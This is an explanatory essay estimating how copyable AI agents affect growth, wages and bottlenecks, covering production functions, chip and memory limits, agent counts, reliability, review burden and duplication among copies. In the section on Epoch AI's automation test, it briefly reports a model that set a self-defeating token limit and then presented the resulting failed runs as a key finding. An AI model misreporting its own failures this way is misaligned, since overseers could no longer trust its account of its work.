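# Copyable AI Workers: How to Estimate Their Effect on Growth, Wages and Bottlenecks

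## What a copyable worker changes in the theory of growth

Growth theory explains how an economy's output rises over time through the inputs to production, mainly machines, people and knowledge. For most of the theory's history, economists assumed that people were the one input an economy couldn't manufacture. A country can build more factories and roads as it gets richer, but it gains workers only through births and immigration, and each worker needs about twenty years of upbringing and schooling. AI puts that assumption in doubt. An AI worker, or agent, is one continuously running copy of an AI model that carries out tasks, and a firm with spare hardware can start another in moments. Whether this leads to a modest gain or a break with the economic record of the past century and a half depends on quantities that one can try to estimate, and growth theory offers a way to combine them.

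### Copies and capacity

A trained model is a file, a very large set of numbers that took months of computing to find. Copying the file is quick and nearly free. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the ability to "be replicated almost instantaneously" among the traits of AI labor, which is true of the file.

The file does no work until someone loads it into a chip's memory and powers the chip, and each additional copy running at the same time needs more chips, memory and electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, adds that copies need communication and maintenance, and that a particular job may require local information, tools and permissions. It warns that the number of copies is therefore an inadequate measure of what they can do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the hardware limit by setting AI labor equal to computing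 power multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it. Doubling either doubles the labor, but copying the file without increasing either adds none.

The supply of AI labor can multiply within a year, but physical limits keep it from multiplying overnight. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* from the research organization Epoch AI, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The capacity to run agents has grown faster still, because newer chips have improved at serving models by more than their raw speed would suggest. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that 4.6-fold growth with 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity as a whole. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made from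 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. They treat the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, as the bottleneck on chip output, and note that data center construction could delay the use of chips that already exist. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025.

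### The production function

Economists summarize how inputs become output with a production function. The standard one is

Y = A K^θ L^(1−θ)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles, chips), L is labor, and A is the stock of ideas, meaning everything people know about turning capital and labor into goods. The exponent θ measures how much capital matters. In a competitive economy, where each input earns what its last unit adds, θ is also capital's share of national income. A value of about 0.4 is reasonable and perhaps slightly high: Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from a capital share of 33 percent, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give labor an exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for capital.

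Suppose θ = 0.4 and an economy with 100 units of capital produces 100 units of output. If workers and ideas stay fixed, adding 100 units of capital raises output by 32 units, the next 100 by 23 and the next 100 by 19. Capital has diminishing returns, just as a second computer on the same desk helps less than the first. Ten times the capital yields only about 2.5 times the output.

Saving can't overcome this. Suppose a country invests a fixed fraction of its output every year. As capital accumulates, each new machine adds less output, and so less new investment, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises in proportion to the number of machines. Eventually replacement absorbs all the investment and the capital stock stops growing. More labor could keep growth going, but output can't buy much of it, so human labor has limited growth. Trammell and Korinek describe this as an asymmetry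 in which capital accumulates along with output but labor doesn't, and the scarcer of the two holds output back.

If output can buy labor as well as capital, increasing both tenfold gives ten times the output, and returns no longer diminish. Erdil and Besiroglu call such labor "accumulable", and the case for explosive growth (more than about 30 percent a year) starts from it. But both inputs have to grow. Ten times the labor with the same buildings and equipment gives only about four times the output, so adding many AI workers to an otherwise unchanged economy would also bring diminishing returns.

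The argument so far assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a restaurant kitchen, gas and electric burners replace each other almost perfectly, so σ between them is very high. σ between cooks and waiters is low, because a restaurant with twenty cooks and one waiter serves few dinners, and hiring another cook barely helps. When σ is below 1, every input is essential and the scarce one limits total output, however much of the others is added. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that combine in this way weak links. The function above has σ of exactly 1 between capital and labor, so extra capital helps less and less, but output has no upper limit. Based on the empirical literature, Trammell and Korinek put the true figure today at no more than 1. If it is below 1, the gains from adding capital alone shrink even faster than in the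 example.

Whether AI workers substitute for or complement another input depends largely on which two inputs we compare. An AI worker that can do everything an accountant does is a substitute for the accountant. If it can do only the calculations, it is closer to a complement, because the accountant still has to do the rest of the job.

### Ideas, and the people who find them

That leaves A. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a nearly twentyfold increase that capital alone can't explain. Economists now favor an explanation that goes back to Paul Romer's 1990 work, which Charles Jones summarizes in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023).

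Most goods, such as a computer or an hour of a surgeon's time, serve one user at a time. But once somebody has worked out calculus or the design of a vaccine, any number of people can use that idea at once. The usual term is "nonrival"; Jones prefers "infinitely usable". Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, whereas one new idea can make them all more productive. Living standards therefore depend on the total number of ideas ever found, rather than on ideas per person.

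In the production function, doubling capital and labor doubles output with ideas held fixed, because a second factory can use the same blueprint as the first. If the blueprint also improves, output more than doubles.

The same distinction applies to the AI worker. Jones's examples of ideas include a state-of-the-art machine language algorithm, and his examples of ordinary goods include a computer. The trained model is an idea, like the algorithm. Each running copy also needs computing capacity, which is scarce like any other ordinary good.

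Researchers are an input to growth because they find new ideas. Jones argues that in the long run the growth rate of living standards depends on the *growth* in the number of researchers, because ideas get harder to find and keeping up a constant pace of discovery has taken more and more researchers. The share of the population doing research must eventually level off. After that, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, and birth rates in rich countries already point to a shrinking population. An AI worker that can do research loosens this limit as well. It would enter the production function in both L and, through its discoveries, A.

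### Level effects and growth effects

Economists distinguish a level effect, which raises output once, from a growth effect, which raises the rate at which output keeps rising. While a level effect is under way, it is very easy to mistake for a growth effect.

Schooling is the clearest case. During the twentieth century the average American worker gained just under one year of education per decade. A year of schooling raises a worker's productivity by about 6 percent, so Jones credits education with about 0.5 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s. But schooling can't lengthen forever. Once it stops lengthening, annual growth loses that half point, though workers keep the skills they have.

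Jones sorts the rest of the 2 percent in the same way. A rising share of people in work contributed 0.2 points, more research effort relative to the size of the economy 0.7, and a better allocation of talent and resources 0.3. These contributions must all end. Only the remaining 0.3 points, which come from population growth increasing the number of researchers, could in principle continue. Capital per unit of output contributed nothing because the capital stock grew in step with output. Machines were still useful, but the growth in capital followed growth that started elsewhere.

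The same test applies to AI. Suppose AI workers double an economy's effective labor over twenty years, capital keeps pace, and the number of AI workers then stays constant. Annual growth runs about 3.5 percentage points above normal for those twenty years, then returns to normal, leaving output twice as high as it would otherwise have been. That would be a large level effect, but extrapolating from growth in year fifteen would greatly overestimate later output. A lasting growth effect requires the supply of AI labor to keep expanding, or the AI workers to keep finding ideas at a faster rate. In Jones's theory, even a large one-time increase in the number of researchers raises growth only temporarily and ends as a level effect.

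### Hanson's economy with manufactured labor

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what happens to a standard growth model if labor becomes a product, first in a 1998 version and then in the full 2001 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. His model adds ordinary computers as an input to the production function above and makes the unusual assumption that total labor is human labor plus the labor of machines that can fill any human job. The economy can use its output to buy these machines at the going price of computers.

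At first, computers cost too much for anyone to build machine workers, and the economy behaves as it always has. As computer prices keep falling, a machine worker eventually earns enough to repay its cost, and investors build as many as the economy will employ. Wages are then tied to the cost of the machines, so they fall along with computer prices.

Hanson chose what he considered conservative numbers. Human labor has an exponent of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. These add up to less than 1, so even increasing all inputs together meets diminishing returns. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. Growth before machine workers is then, in percent a year,

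(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

and with them

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45.

The numerator adds up the outside sources of growth, each multiplied by its weight. The denominator is what remains after subtracting the weight of every input that output can buy. The smaller it is, the more strongly growth reinforces itself. When machines take over the role of labor, its weight of 0.25 moves from people to computers. World output, which had doubled every 16 years, then doubles every 18 months, a continuously compounded growth rate of 45 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu quote Hanson's result slightly lower, as 40 percent. If some jobs remain exclusively human, with a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

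The tenfold jump in the two lines of arithmetic comes from two changes. The divisor roughly halves, which doubles growth. The other factor of five comes from the numerator, almost all of it from the assumption about computer prices. With prices halving every four years, growth with machine workers is about 25 percent. With constant prices it is only 4.3 percent, still above the 2.9 percent the model gives with constant prices and no machine workers.

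Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed pace. Moving less than one percentage point of weight from human labor to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. With a further tenth of a point, there was no steady growth rate and growth kept accelerating. Such extreme sensitivity to one input is a reason to distrust any single number from such models, including the frightening ones.

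Hanson mentioned in passing that a projection from historical growth trends, with large uncertainty, had the economy starting to double every one to two years around 2025. That didn't happen. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still describes US growth as stable at roughly 2 percent, though he thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise it. The supply of machine labor has nevertheless grown more or less as Hanson modeled. His formulas imply a machine workforce that multiplies about 2.2-fold a year, and AI computing capacity has lately been growing faster than that. But machines can't yet do every human job, as his model assumes they can, and the machine workforce started from a small base. The long record of 2 percent growth doesn't settle whether AI will raise it, because steam engines and electricity took over tasks but never gave the economy a general worker that could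 be built to order.

An estimate for real AI workers has to replace Hanson's assumptions with measurements, with each step using the result of the one before. It starts with the number of copies that the available chips can run and converts that number into useful labor, allowing for poor or duplicated work. It then adds this labor to production, alongside the tasks AI can't do, and next to research, with a check on the equipment and experiments that research needs. The extra output funds more chips, power and robots. Wages come after that because they depend on all the earlier steps. The last step is to test the whole chain against what has happened in the economy.

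## Counting the workers that the chips can run

Four quantities, multiplied together, give the size of an AI workforce:

full-time equivalents = chips × agents per chip × (weekly hours run ÷ 40) × share of computing power

Full-time equivalents are the number of people working 40 hours a week who would supply the same hours. The share is the fraction of all computing power used for the work in question, such as paid work for customers or research inside an AI company. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, overestimating any one of them by a factor of two doubles the answer.

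### Starting from memory

Li and Bye's estimate of tens to hundreds of millions of agents summarizes a longer report in which Li worked through the first three quantities for the whole world, starting with memory. An AI chip combines advanced logic (the processor itself), high-bandwidth memory, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Chip designers can get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but they already use nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, so making more AI chips requires producing more memory. Packaging is about as scarce, and in some quarters it could be the limit instead.

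Li calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be supplied with the memory that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 through 2027. He then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models (the most capable ones). The total depends heavily on the model. According to Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the same memory could run 30 to 60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

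An agent can run through nights and weekends, so Li assumed that each one works all 168 hours of the week. Each agent then works as many hours as 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time employees, and the range for frontier models becomes roughly 140 to 720 million full-time equivalents. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is 8 billion, about one for every person alive. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

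Most of these chips don't exist yet. If the capacity shipped each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, as it has since 2024, then for every unit shipped in 2025 there are 2.5 in 2026 and 6.25 in 2027. Chips shipped in 2027 would then make up 64 percent of the total, and all the chips shipped by the end of 2026 could run a little over a third of the agents in Li's count.

### Agents per chip

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with the agent's context, which is everything the agent has read and written so far in its task. All the agents on a machine share one reading of the parameters, so adding agents spreads that reading time over more tokens. But each agent has its own context, and a long one takes up memory and reading time that other agents could have used.

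Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) measures how much this matters, using Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, and the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The model's parameters fill 500 gigabytes. The stored context for one request of 8,000 tokens takes only about 0.28 gigabytes, but the cost rises steeply with length:

| Context read for each 1,000 tokens written | Output of all 3.4 million chips, tokens per second | Sessions per chip, at most |
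|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 4 |

The last column follows from the article's assumption that every user should get at least 35 tokens a second. Making the context 16 times longer cuts the number of sessions to one-fortieth. These figures already allow for real-world inefficiency. Calibration against 111 test runs lowered the estimated output of a 72-chip rack from a theoretical 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

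Agents belong toward the bottom of the table. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long sessions with many steps have dominated commercial use of AI models since November 2025, and its benchmark includes sessions of more than a million tokens. In such sessions, according to the paper, the machine can reuse more than 95 percent of the context it has already processed, so the bottom row may be too pessimistic. Even so, estimating agents per chip from a test of short chatbot exchanges could overcount the workforce many times over.

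### Counting tokens instead of sessions

In October 2025, a year before Li's report, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch AI divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number of tokens in a day of human work.

OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips) for running its models, or 44 percent of its total. Given the likely size of GPT-5, its main model at the time, that was enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, was about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

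Deciding how many tokens make up a day of human work was harder. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that measure, OpenAI's output equaled the work of 80 million people. But on software tasks from the AI evaluator METR, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same output equals 2.4 to 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million is a compromise between these two methods. An older method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers.

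The 7 million of 2025 covers a single company's chips at one moment, while the hundreds of millions of 2026 covers three years of world production, so the two figures don't form a trend. They also measure different things, though a rough conversion is possible. A session that writes 35 tokens a second without pause produces 3 million tokens a day. That is the work of about 13 people if measured by thinking speed, or between 0.4 and 3.8 people if measured by METR's tasks. Li's method counts 24 hours as three eight-hour workdays, so a session does the work of three people, which is near the top of METR's range and well below the figure from thinking speed.

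Counting sessions avoids having to estimate how much work a token represents, but it ignores speed. A company can use the same chips to run fewer agents faster. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, one company runs about a million AI copies at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of its computing power. That is about a million workers by session count, but 50 million after adjusting for speed.

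The 7 million figure already counts full-time workers, because the calculation divides a whole day's tokens by one workday's worth. Multiplying it by 4.2 to account for nights and weekends would count those hours twice.

### A running example

If the world has 100 million agents, a round number within Li's range, and they run nonstop, they supply the hours of 420 million full-time employees. If 20 percent of computing power serves paid work, as Li and Bye conservatively assume, customers get the hours of 84 million full-time employees. The next step is to estimate how much an agent's hour is worth compared with an hour of a person's work.

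The assumption of 20 percent is plausible, though nobody has measured the share for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, and other kinds of systems, such as those that choose what people see on Instagram. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its products and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and training took the larger part. If all five leading developers split their computing power as OpenAI did in 2025, serving customers would take a little under 25 percent of the world total. Agents that other companies run on open models would raise that figure,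 while chatbot and search traffic would lower it because it isn't agent work.

The share of chips that run AI agents can change faster than the total number of chips. It falls for months when a developer takes chips away from its agents to train a larger model. It can also rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a simple illustration in which the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's computing power, expand it a third faster than the world as a whole, and have about 80 percent within five years.

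Another correction removes chips that companies have bought but can't yet use. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million of them were running, and if it takes two, only 12 million were. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year, so 16 million may be closer. But a lag matters more when shipments grow quickly, because a large share of all chips ever made is then waiting to be installed. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as much computing power as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

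Data centers also need power connections and buildings. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. To reach 12 by the end of that year, capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, somewhat slower than in 2024 and 2025, when it tripled each year. If construction goes roughly to plan, data centers therefore look more like a source of delay through 2027 than a hard limit.

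The number of hours each agent works is also uncertain. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak times and encouraged them to work off-peak, which suggests that demand is uneven over the day. An agent that runs only while its human supervisor is at work supplies 40 hours a week, the same as one employee, so the factor of 4.2 falls to 1.

The example changes as follows, in millions:

| Assumption | Agents | Full-time equivalents | In paid work, at 20 percent |
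|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 | 420 | 84 |
| One-quarter installation lag | 80 | 336 | 67 |
| Two-quarter installation lag | 60 | 252 | 50 |
| Agents run half the hours of the week | 100 | 210 | 42 |
| Low end of Li's frontier range | 33 | 139 | 28 |
| High end of Li's frontier range | 171 | 718 | 144 |
| All chips run DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,900 | 7,980 | 1,596 |

The choice of model makes more difference than everything else in the table combined. It is also the choice that depends most on how good the cheaper models become.

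### The falling price of performance

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, draw on a study that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science questions at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score at four hundredths of a cent a question.

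The rate of decline varies considerably around the average. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. They fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition removes it.

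Other estimates differ. Epoch AI earlier put the decline at 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also covers software engineering, finds a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. A decline of around tenfold a year is a reasonable summary, though the true rate for any particular kind of work may well be several times higher or lower.

Multiplying the number of agents by 13 for every year that passes would be right only if the price reflected the cost of running the model, the new agents did no better than the old ones, and total spending on AI stayed the same. When a price falls because a company cuts its markup, the chips can't run any more agents than before. The 13-fold figure also includes the effect of better chips, so multiplying it by a separate estimate of chip improvement would count the same gain twice.

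The study is more useful for judging how long the advantage of cheap models takes to appear. DeepSeek V4 Pro lets the same chips run 19 times as many agents as the running example assumes. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a 19-fold fall takes about 14 months. If that trend holds and mostly reflects real savings in computing power, the chips of 2027 could run billions of agents as good as today's best, perhaps a year or so after those chips come into use. Companies might not run that many, though, because customers have so far kept moving to newer, more expensive models, and hardware still limits how many of the newest agents can run.

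A benchmark price isn't the price of finished work, either. When Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. If a job takes three attempts and an hour of a person's time to check, a 13-fold fall in the price of each attempt doesn't reduce the cost of that hour. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

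### Scarce chips

Over the same period, chips have become harder to get. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* notes that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. AI performance can still get cheaper, because the cost of an answer is the price of chip time multiplied by the chip time it needs. If chip time costs 30 percent more and a given score costs one-thirteenth as much, the chip time needed to reach that score would have to fall about 17-fold in a year, or somewhat less if companies also cut their margins.

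Demand explains the higher rents. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the capacity to serve a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, has been growing about tenfold a year. The comparison is loose, since some of those tokens come from small models that need little hardware. The article also estimates that if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips in the earlier table could easily supply that for short requests, but for requests of 128,000 tokens, demand could be up to eight times their capacity. Prices for large models will probably rise, and everyday users will probably move to smaller ones.

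Supply growth may also be slowing. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. New capacity has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year, after a surge in 2023 that Josh You describes in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Total capacity can't grow faster than new capacity for long, and Li already found a lower rate of 2.6-fold for the latest year. A forecast that extends the 3.3-fold rate and then adds the gain from newer chips would probably be too high.

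Tight memory supply makes a sudden acceleration before 2028 unlikely. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more...*, reports a December forecast from the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now account for about half of the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip. One of these, DRAM, is also used to make high-bandwidth memory. IDC expects supply to stay tight through 2027 and ease only in the second half of 2028, with new capacity going first to AI and servers. Phones and PCs absorb the shortage, and IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027.

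This is mildly reassuring for Li's estimate, because the buyers he counts on are the ones manufacturers serve first. It also limits how far the estimate could be too low, because even if AI companies took all the memory that now goes to everyone else, their supply would only about double, which is less than one year's growth at the recent pace. Growth beyond that has to come from new factories or from running more agents on the same memory. Energy and materials matter more over a longer period, when AI output may pay for expansion.

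It's less certain that customers will want so many agents at today's prices. Li and Bye calculate that selling 20 percent of the computing power at current rates would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. For the 20 million agents doing paid work in the running example, that is about $15 to $30 for each hour an agent runs. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, but at that rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So either revenue will have to grow faster, prices will have to fall, or some of the capacity will go to other uses or stand idle. Li and Bye leave open whether there will be a glut of agents. If there is, fewer agents will have paid work than the example assumes, and its estimate of 84 million full-time equivalents will be too high even if every chip is installed.

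## Converting running copies into useful labor

An hour of an agent's running time replaces an hour of a person's work only if the agent can do the task, gets it right, needs nobody to check it and isn't repeating what another copy has already done. These conditions seldom all hold. For tasks that an agent can do at all, a simple formula covers the rest:

net labor per agent-hour = s × p × (1 − d) − c

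Here s is the number of hours a person would need to do the work an agent attempts in one hour, and p is the share of that work good enough to use. Of the usable work, d is the share that duplicates another copy's, and c is the human time spent instructing the agent and checking its output. Multiplying the result by the number of full-time equivalents gives effective labor, the number of human workers who would get the same amount done.

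On METR's software tasks, a GPT-5 session running around the clock in 2025 did the daily work of 0.4 to 3.8 people. Averaging that work over 24 hours gives an s between about 0.1 and 1.3.

### Which tasks an agent can finish

Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, when it had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that ten people with AI could now do most of the council's work. He thinks AI under senior direction could do 95 percent of his earlier job there as a junior staffer, which was mostly analysis, data memos and drafting. It couldn't do the chair's job of briefing the president, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings. He expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, a neighboring office that hires similar people, to be safer because they spend their days running meetings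 and building coalitions. An occupation's prestige or required education is therefore a poor guide to how much of it agents can do. These estimates are one former manager's judgment, and he says many friends and former colleagues disagreed.

Tests on finished work give lower figures. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web development, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out. Fable 5 already has successors, so the current figure is probably higher.

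In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of the house style.

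Hong and colleagues count a score of 65 percent as a failed task, not as a p of 0.65, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. On these tasks, p was close to zero for an employer who needs work that is ready to use, and higher for one willing to pay somebody to find and fix the mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two newer models and four others again fell short of the employee standard in the November round. The sample is small and comes from a single employer, but models do reach the standard on some tasks. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

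### Success rates and the cost of checking

Small differences in reliability greatly affect how often an agent completes long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. It completes 90 percent of one-hour tasks and 43 percent of eight-hour tasks, but only about 1.5 percent of forty-hour tasks. If the chance falls to 1 percent, those completion rates rise to 99, 92 and 67 percent. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, so their success rates may fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

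Someone also has to check the work. If a task takes a person four hours to do and one hour to check, an agent that succeeds half the time saves 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 hour per attempt. Raising its success rate to 75 percent doubles the saving to two hours. If checking takes two hours, the agent with the 50 percent success rate saves nothing, no matter how many copies run. Automatic tests reduce checking time to nearly zero, which is one reason agents have become useful in programming sooner than in most other work.

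Programming also offers the best evidence on how checking affects a whole organization. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

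Some of that increase came from changes that affected everyone at the company. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods estimated an average gain of only 14 to 18 percent, with wide uncertainty, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was also unusually favorable to AI, with no limits on how much developers could use it.

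Spending on AI was a poor measure of the labor it supplied. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on the main coding tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

Checking became the bottleneck. Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring but a coarse test of quality. The human time per change (c in the formula) fell partly because people checked less, and it's hard to know how much of the checking they dropped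 was necessary.

A merged pull request is still only a step toward a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. For developers using all of them, output at each stage multiplied as follows:

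| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work of reviewing, combining and launching software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which is low enough for that human effort to severely limit total output. In most of the four app marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps aren't very good or users haven't found them yet. The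 data leave out most software that companies write for internal use, where the results could differ.

Both studies measure people working with AI, so neither gives a value for an agent working alone. They do give a reason to measure output as late in the process as possible. Counting lines of code would imply that AI had added the equivalent of 16 programmers for each existing one, while counting releases would imply less than a third of a programmer.

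### When copies repeat one another

A thousand agents can process a thousand different invoices without getting in each other's way. In a search for a new drug or a proof, several of them may find the same thing, and the second discovery adds nothing. Economists describe this with the duplication parameter, λ:

pace of discovery ∝ (parallel effort)^λ

One percent more parallel effort speeds up discovery by λ percent. If λ is 1, a hundred times the effort makes discovery a hundred times as fast. At λ = 0.5 it makes discovery only ten times as fast, and at λ = 0.25 about three times.

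This formula compares two levels of effort, so taking the square root of 84 million workers doesn't give a number of effective workers. Counting the same labor in hours would give a different answer. The formula also covers only effort that runs in parallel. An agent that thinks ten times faster can use each result to choose its next step, which ten agents working side by side can't do unless they constantly exchange what they find. The formula also shouldn't be used to lower the estimated value of agents doing separate routine jobs.

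Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other because they have the same knowledge and the same gaps. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and several copies vote. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 90 percent of the time with three copies and 99 percent with eleven. If they all make the same mistakes, eleven copies are still right only 80 percent of the time and cost eleven times as much to run. For cases between these extremes, statisticians calculate the equivalent number of independent voters as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, ten copies are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 3.3.

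*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that the first few identical agents raise accuracy, but the gain from each further one quickly approaches zero. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way count as one source of information. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope as their team grows. It gives a method for estimating, from a small pilot, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence and whether that number keeps rising as the team grows or reaches a limit.

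Mixing models from different companies may help less than hoped. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a test of how agents follow company policies. When models from two different labs both failed a task, they shared at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, against a baseline of 30 percent. Toloka sells AI training data, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such failures.

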